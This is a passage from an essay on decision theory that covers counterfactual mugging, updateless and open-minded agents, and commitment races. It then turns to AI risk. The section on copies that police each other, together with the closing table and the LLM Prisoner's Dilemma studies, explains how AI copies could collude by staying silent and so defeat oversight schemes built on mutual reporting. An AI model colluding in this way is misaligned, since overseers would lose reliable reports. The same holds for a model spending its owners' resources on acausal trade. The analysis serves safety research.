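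Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives in Procreation than CDT agents. That is true among people who exist. But a CDT father wouldn't have had children either, so a comparison that included everyone who might have existed would be less favorable to CDT.

### Why trust old beliefs?

Several people have objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her present credences, not by ones she has given up. Meacham replies that it is hard to turn this into an argument. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objection assumes its conclusion. If it means what cohesive decision theory recommends, an agent who follows that theory already does what is reasonable by her present credences. If the critic is instead asking why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, Meacham answers that it gives intuitively correct verdicts, such as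 letting Eve stay in the Garden.

This reply shows that cohesive agents are not incoherent. Their theory must still be judged by its verdicts about cases. Meacham accepts that some of these verdicts are unwelcome, including the advice that an alcoholic go to the bar and not drink, but the verdict in Bomb is far worse.

Deciding from the prior also requires choosing which prior to use, since the agent has had many sets of beliefs. Suppose Omega tosses the coin on Monday, a friend tells her on Wednesday that it landed tails, and Omega asks for the money on Friday. By Tuesday's beliefs she should pay, and by Thursday's she should refuse. Going back to ur-priors, the credences she ought to have had with no evidence, makes the choice of date less arbitrary. But it also makes her act depend on what those credences are, a question that may have no right answer.

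Suppose the coin is replaced with the question of whether Mars has life. Omega truthfully tells two people that it does not, and asks each for $100. If there had been life, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone it expected to pay. Paying is the better policy for someone whose prior credence in life on Mars was above 1/101, or about 1%. For someone who started at 5%, paying is worth 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405. For someone who started at 0.1%, it is worth −$89.90. The two people now agree about Mars and want the same things, yet if they decide from their priors, one should pay and the other should refuse. An objective Bayesian can say that one of them started with the wrong credence, but then has to say what the right one was.

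The payments can also add up. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) considers counterfactual muggings that repeat on a single toss. If Omega comes back every day for a year about the same coin, each payment is worth $4,950 from the prior standpoint, so an updateless agent pays every time. If the coin landed tails, she pays $36,500 over the year because she would have received $3.65 million had it landed heads. Many people who would pay once would probably stop long before the end of the year.

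### A mathematical coin

Omega could also use a mathematical fact. Suppose it asks for $100 because the twentieth decimal digit of pi, which is 6, is even, and would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd. Most people don't know this digit and would give even and odd 50% each, so they would be willing to commit to paying before working it out.

With an ordinary coin, the prior gives some probability to a possible world in which it landed heads, but there is no possible world in which the twentieth decimal of pi is odd. A perfect Bayesian is certain of every mathematical truth from the start, so she would refuse to pay even when deciding from her earliest prior. An agent deciding from the prior will pay only if that prior leaves mathematical facts uncertain as well as events. In the discussion below *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai notes that UDT1.0 and UDT1.1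 do update on logical facts, and that a later version, UDT2, was an attempt to fix this "in a not very satisfying way".

Anyone who accepts the precommitment argument for coins has no obvious reason to reject it for digits, since in both cases the agent would have signed the contract beforehand. But the agent can't set aside all her mathematics, because she needs some of it to work out that $10,000 is more than $100, and nobody has a principled rule for how much to set aside.

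Omega's task is also harder. With an ordinary coin, it can find out what she would do after tails by running a copy of her and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. If it tells the copy that an odd digit is even, the copy can check, so Omega would have to tamper with the copy's arithmetic. In a 2023 draft, Martín Soto found no principled way to decide which parts of the calculation to alter.

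### Caring about one's actual self

Dai thinks one version of Bomb succeeds as an objection to updatelessness, at least as a theory for humans. In a reply below Demski's comment, Dai points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, so the predictor should have put no bomb there. In that case the bomb must be a mistake, and the prediction didn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so even an updateless agent takes Right.

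If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she is a causal agent who cares only about what happens to the original. Then she ratifies both taking Right and taking Left. If she expects to take Right, the original and the simulation both see a bomb, and she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save the original $100 if she is the simulation but burn her to death if she is the original, so she sticks to Right. If she expects to take Left, the original almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and sticks to Left.

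Dai's agent is selfish in a different way, which Dai calls indexical. The agent cares about whoever she is now. She reasons that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't express such values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, with nothing to mark which person in them is "me". It can give some copies more weight than others, but the weights can't change when she learns which copy she is.

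Another reader objected that even this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but thought she could answer that she hadn't bound herself, and Dai wasn't sure how to reply to that. The reader then suggested that she adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who have seen a bomb and had made no commitment. She would then take Right. Dai replied that this would replace her old values with a stranger kind of selfishness, which she might want to think about for a long time before adopting.

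Dai concludes that this is a problem for a theory of human decisions but not for designing AI systems, because there seems to be no reason to give an AI indexically selfish values. Such values probably also explain part of the resistance to paying Omega. Someone who cares about how her own life actually goes, and not about how it would have gone if the coin had landed heads, has no motive to pay. Treating dollars as utilities doesn't remove this preference, because the preference is about which dollars count.

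### Revising the prior

An updateless agent needs a prior that covers every possibility, and no real agent has one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of a possibility her prior left out. They worry that AI systems racing to commit first might commit before they have thought of something important.

They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or dares to drive on. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. She adopts the policy of always daring, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve. Then the opponent dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and dare no matter what they predict.

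If Alice had thought of crazy drivers at the start and given them a probability of c, always daring would have been worth −10c. Swerving whenever the opponent dares would have been worth −1, because a normal opponent would then dare as well. Swerving is therefore better if c is above 1/10. Alice can now respond in different ways:

- Closed-minded: she ignores the new possibility and keeps daring.
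- Open-minded: she asks what c should have been at the start, given what she can now conceive of, and swerves only if it is above 1/10.
- Updateful: she swerves, because the opponent has already dared and −1 is better than −10.

An open-minded Alice has changed her prior but has not conditioned on what the opponent did. If she thinks only 5% of drivers are crazy, she still dares, even though the opponent has already dared and she is certain to crash.

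An open-minded agent can be exploited. If Alice would settle on c = 1/2, a normal opponent who foresees this will dare to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid this kind of exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best by the revised prior. They prefer to follow the best policy and accept some exploitation. They also allow that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example because others can predict a simpler agent more easily. This weakens the claim that updateless agents never want to change their theory.

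The proposal also needs a rule for setting the new prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between old credences when new possibilities appear, but a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022), finds that the usual arguments for conditioning on evidence support several conflicting rules when applied to growing awareness, and that some of these rules seem too weak and others too strong. Open-mindedness also doesn't help in Bomb, where the agent has thought of everything that matters and Left is still the best policy.

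### Commitment or metaphysics?

In two posts from July 2026, Elias Schmied tries to explain why the argument has gone on so long. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that updateless theorists have been doing "commitment theory", which concerns the choices we should force on our future selves, rather than decision theory, which concerns which choices are rational. Its central proposal is to make a single commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays Omega and takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that these acts are irrational.

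In comments on commitment theory, Schmied describes it as another way of framing updatelessness, separate from the choice between EDT and CDT. Schmied also conceded to a reader that cooperation between similar agents doesn't need updatelessness, only the right account of what depends on what. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma supports this, since updating makes no difference there.

But the type of dependence still affects which commitments are worth making. The predictor in Bomb ran the simulation long ago. A causal agent who makes Schmied's commitment today can't change the simulation's result, so she has no reason to include Bomb in the commitment. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell whether they would make the commitment. That may be true, but then the commitment no longer covers Bomb for causal agents.

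The other limit, which the precommitment argument also faced, is that an agent who never made the commitment has nothing to be loyal to. The newly created AI in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* is in this position, since it faces blackmail the moment it exists. Schmied argues that its refusal makes sense only given some metaphysical claim, for instance that other branches are real. Schmied finds such claims plausible, and *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that contains both posts, goes on to defend them.

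One reply is that every decision theory requires agents to imagine things that never happen, such as the acts they don't choose. Schmied answers that an agent could have made those acts real by choosing them, whereas the AI has to imagine that the threat in front of it never arrived, and it can't make that true.

Another reply is that the AI might itself be the predictor's model of the AI. Schmied says its calculations would match FDT's only if it were as unsure of having its present experiences as it would be with no evidence of them, which hardly anyone could believe of themselves.

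The AI might also care about unreal alternatives without believing in them. Schmied dismisses this as a formal trick, arguing that people care only about what they think, at some level, is real. That seems too quick, since a driver who falls asleep at the wheel and hits nobody may feel ashamed for years about what could have happened. Still, few people care about such things enough to burn for them.

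In an exchange with Carlsmith that Schmied quotes, Soares wrote that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" is a valid argument against the position, but that the charge of passing up guaranteed payoffs is not. A critic who accepts those terms has to show that the agent is wrong about what her choice can affect, not just that taking Left is horrifying.

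## Do the two features create different risks in AI systems?

People rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or anyone who can predict their choices almost perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems may often meet both, because developers can copy their weights and other agents may be able to read their source code. An AI's behavior in these cases could depend on which links between choice and outcome it counts, and on whether it updates on what it observes.

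### Copies that police each other

Several proposals for controlling powerful AI systems use one system to check another. In a scheme called debate, for example, two AIs argue before a human judge, and each can win by exposing the other's errors. MacDermott and colleagues observe that such schemes aim for mutual defection as a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Each AI exposes the other because that gives it a better result whatever the other does.

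Suppose an overseer runs two copies of an AI. Both have misbehaved, and each can report the other. An AI earns 1 point by reporting its copy and loses 3 if its copy reports it.

| | Copy reports | Copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | −2 | 1 |
| Stay silent | −3 | 0 |

A causal agent reports, since reporting is worth 1 more point whatever its copy does. An evidential agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it expects −2 from reporting and 0 from silence, and it stays silent. An FDT agent also stays silent. The copies can do this without communicating, so blocking all communication between them wouldn't make them report.

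As in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, updating makes no difference, so an EDT agent can defeat the scheme without being updateless. An updateless causal agent still reports, unless it chose its policy before the developer copied it.

An evidential agent may stay silent even if the other AI isn't an exact copy of it. If staying silent raises the probability of the other AI's silence by d, the agent gains 3d points on average and gives up 1, so it stays silent whenever d is above a third. Two different models with overlapping training data might well exceed that threshold. An FDT agent has to ask whether the other AI runs the same decision function as it does, and Kollin's twins show how unclear this is for reasoners who are merely similar. Evidential dependence therefore probably puts more pairs of systems at risk than logical dependence does.

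The overseer could change the payoffs. If an AI gained 3 points for reporting its copy and lost 1 for being reported, two copies that reported each other would get 2 points each, so even copies that expected to act alike would report. But two AIs that misbehaved and reported each other would then score higher than two that behaved well.

Causal agents can collude as well, but they need an ordinary reason, such as fear that the other will retaliate in a later round.

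The same disposition could also help AI agents working for different people avoid wasteful conflicts without a contract or a mediator. Whether that is good depends on who else it affects. Two pricing agents that decline to undercut each other earn more for their owners, but customers pay more.

### Agents out of reach

An evidential agent can also have reasons to cooperate with agents it will never affect. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain another agent that faces a similar decision but is too far away for any signal to pass between them. Each can spend a unit of resources on its own goals or turn it into something worth three units to the other. A causal agent keeps the unit. An evidential agent gives it away if doing so raises the other agent's probability of giving by more than one third. People call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or acausal trade if the two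 sides work out terms by modelling each other.

If the correlation is real, both sides get more of what they want. The danger is that an AI would use its owners' resources for strangers' goals, based on guesses that nobody can check.

An AI might also give in to distant threats. Suppose it believes that a remote agent will do something terrible unless that agent forecasts that the AI will obey. A causal agent ignores the threat, since obeying can't change anything so far away. An updateful evidential agent may obey, because obeying is evidence that the terrible thing won't happen, just as paying the letter-writer was evidence of a house without termites. An updateless evidential agent may refuse, because it considers which policy would lead to fewer threats.

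### Commitments made in ignorance

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the best-known danger of updatelessness, a race to make commitments. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver sees this and swerves. Kokotajlo calls agents who care only about the expected consequences of their acts both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten anyone who might back down, and they back down themselves when the threat against them is credible. Two such agents would each want to commit first, which leaves them little time to think.

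In the earlier game of Chicken, the payoff was −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. Suppose a driver expects that she will have to swerve if she waits, and her credence that the other driver has already committed is q. Committing now has an expected payoff of −10q and waiting has a payoff of −1, so she commits if q is below 10%. If both drivers reason this way and both have credences below 10%, they both commit and crash.

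Becoming updateless is, in Kokotajlo's words, "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". The agent adopts whatever policy is best by its prior, and if it does this early, that prior contains little information about the other agents it will meet. A causal agent has a reason to take this step, as the self-rewriting agents in the earlier cases did, if others will later learn of it. So developers can't rule out commitment races just by building an AI that follows CDT.

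Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. For one, it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These can clash. For example, two AIs, A and B, must divide a pie, and both get nothing if they disagree. A values a share at its size, and B values a share at its square root, so each extra slice is worth less to B than the one before. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 61.8%. If A insists on the first and B on the second, A demands 66.7% and B demands 38.2%, which add up to 104.9%. Each has committed to punishing bullies and regards the other's demand as bullying, so they fail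 to agree and both get nothing.

One objection is that costly fights and surrender to threats are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself simply by altering its code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

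### Making and refusing threats

The main practical benefit that defenders claim for updatelessness is resistance to blackmail. The trader who would refuse to pay never receives the virus. An updateless causal agent also gets this benefit, provided it settles on its policy before the blackmailer examines that policy.

Updatelessness also makes an agent's own threats more credible. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat is usually a pure loss for the agent, so an updateful agent wouldn't do it. A victim who knows this can ignore the threat. An updateless agent does carry it out if that policy looked best from its prior. Suppose the researcher with the virus had settled on releasing it against anyone who might pay, whatever the forecast, and the trader on refusing everyone. Each would lose $150 million, even though each policy might have been the best by its owner's prior.

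### Learning without changing course

Yudkowsky objected that Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) portrayed updateless agents as afraid of information, though they never need to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that they don't, but thought the difficulty was deciding how much an agent's actions should depend on what it learns. A driver who responds to what she learns avoids some crashes but can be exploited. No rule strikes the right balance for every prior, so updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

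This matters for correcting an AI. In the Mars example, someone who began with a 5% credence in life on Mars pays Omega even after learning that there is none. Similarly, an AI that started with badly mistaken beliefs about its overseers could accept the correction and still do what its old beliefs recommended. The danger arises only when someone responds to what the AI would have done if it had learned something else.

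Another commenter on Soto's post suggested that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but should update on the results of its own calculations. Thinking harder would then never put it at a disadvantage, so it would have no reason to commit before thinking. But it would refuse to pay Omega when a digit of pi replaces the coin flip. Soto had doubts about the proposal because philosophers dispute whether a sharp line divides calculation from observation, and because other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they calculate.

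Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Smarter agents would find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a larger share. Soto knows of no convincing argument that their ability to coordinate will improve faster than their ability to take more.

### Which dangers need both features

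We can find the risks that need both features by varying who has seen what. Suppose one of the two misbehaving copies, chosen at random, decides first and the other sees what it did. Suppose also that an extortionist predicts whether an AI will pay, and bases the prediction on either the AI's current policy or only the code it had before it settled on that policy.

| | EDT | CDT | Updateless CDT | Updateless EDT, FDT |
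|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent about a copy when neither has seen the other's choice | yes | no | no | yes |
| Stays silent after seeing that its copy stayed silent | no | no | no | yes |
| Refuses an extortionist who examined its present policy | no | no | yes | yes |
| Refuses an extortionist who examined only its old code | no | no | no | yes |

An EDT agent that has seen its copy stay silent gains a point by reporting, and its report is no longer evidence about anything that matters to it. An updateless agent that counts logical or evidential dependence compares policies that cover both moving first and moving second. Two copies that stay silent in either position get 0 each, while two that stay silent when first and report when second get 1 and −3, an average of −1. So the updateless agent stays silent even after seeing its copy stay silent. An overseer could break up collusion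 between EDT agents by showing each what the other has done, but this wouldn't work on agents with both features.

An AI system also needs both features to refuse the extortionist who has only its old code, so the strongest resistance to blackmail comes with the most persistent form of collusion.

Commitment races with distant agents also require both features. An updateless causal agent gains nothing from a commitment that its rivals will never learn about, but an agent that counts non-causal links may think its rivals are already predicting its reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks such an agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking for long.

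### What trial and error teaches

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how value-based learners handle such problems. These learners estimate the reward from each act and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. The paper proves that any policy such a learner settles on is ratifiable. A ratifiable policy always exists in the paper's setting, but in some problems the learner normally never settles on any policy.

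Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor knows the learner's habits but can't foresee the random choices it makes while experimenting. If the learner takes one box 99% of the time, the opaque box is full 99% of the time, whichever act the learner tries. One box then pays $990,000 on average and two boxes pay $991,000, so the learner starts taking two boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the opaque box less often, but two boxes always pay $1,000 more, so the shift continues until the learner earns about $1,000 a round. If the predictor could foresee every individual choice, the learner would learn to take one box instead.

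Learners that play against copies of themselves are also pushed toward defecting, because defecting gets a higher reward whatever mixture of choices the copies make. This training could therefore reduce collusion, but it could also teach AI systems to fight when they would all do better not to.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats one-boxing as clearly the optimal strategy when Newcomb's problem takes this form, so trial and error can lead a learner far from the best policy. The paper describes environments that use a copy of the agent to work out what the agent would have done after a different history. Omega makes a similar prediction in counterfactual mugging, so such environments could in principle test for updatelessness.

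How people reward an AI also affects which decision theory its behaviour follows. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, where the score is the overseer's estimate of an act's expected utility. The agent's behaviour is influenced by both the decision theory it uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Which of them describes its behaviour depends on the situation.

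### What language models say

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced what is now called DTBench, a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test knowledge of what follows from a theory or a situation, and guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are about the model's own view, such as whether it would take one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the knowledge questions right.

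More capable models also tend to give answers that favour EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this trend, and Anthropic found it again when testing Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Anthropic has since included a decision theory evaluation in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The trend doesn't show that these models are evidentialists, because it fits a growing preference for FDT equally well. EDT and FDT agree on nearly all of the questions, as members of the team behind the question set explain in the discussion below *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests. According to the commentary, Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

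Emery Cooper sorted the 17 relevant questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer to 13 of them, and only two distinguish EDT from the updateless theories. Cooper had already excluded 16 partly non-EDT answers to questions that also involve other issues. One of those questions asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer but may only reflect its view of what assistants are obliged to tell users.

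### What language models do

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They ran each setting ten times. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

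| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | defect at 0%, cooperate fully from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both choices at every score |

The point where the six models switch makes sense if they treat the other player's choice as correlated with their own. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Many models read the score X as the chance that the other player would choose as they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise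 do the opposite, which makes defecting worth 3 − 2X and raises the threshold to 75%.

The models don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model search their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. The idea that players who reason alike will choose alike appeared more often as the score rose, in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended instead to treat the other player as a separate agent it couldn't influence, as a causal agent would. These results don't distinguish evidential from logical dependence, because decision theories based on either one recommend cooperating with a sufficiently close copy.

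The models were also poor judges of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told them that some similarity scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which give no evidence of how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when such a score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

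In another test, five models judged how similar they were to each other after reading each other's answers and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, their answers differed so much that when the models used the true rate of agreement, they nearly always defected and earned 1.02 points on average. When they used their own judgements of similarity on the same questions, they earned 1.62.

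This suggests that AIs that check each other might collude because they think they are alike, even if they aren't. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that agents that fail in the same way could destabilise financial markets. They also found much less cooperation in a game with more than two players, so larger groups of checkers may be less likely to collude. Several of the models they tested were the cheaper versions in their families, and stronger models may examine such scores more carefully.

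### The missing test for updatelessness

None of these studies tests updatelessness separately from the type of dependence. Before choosing, players in Kundu and colleagues' game see nothing that an updateless agent would treat differently, so updating can't affect the choice. The question set has only a few problems where updating would affect the choice, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, team members say they tentatively plan to add more of these problems and to measure updatelessness as a separate dimension. They don't expect to measure updateless EDT and FDT separately, because few cases clearly distinguish the two.

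Two problems from the earlier grid would be enough for a first test:

| | Refuses to pay Omega | Pays Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against an exact copy | CDT | updateless CDT |
| Cooperates with an exact copy | EDT, updateful FDT | updateless EDT, FDT |

The questions would need to specify that Omega bases its forecast on the model's settled policy and that the model is not Omega's simulation, since either detail can change a causal agent's answer. A model that has read about counterfactual mugging may say it would pay even if it wouldn't, so the test should also include less familiar problems in which the model's choice has real effects.
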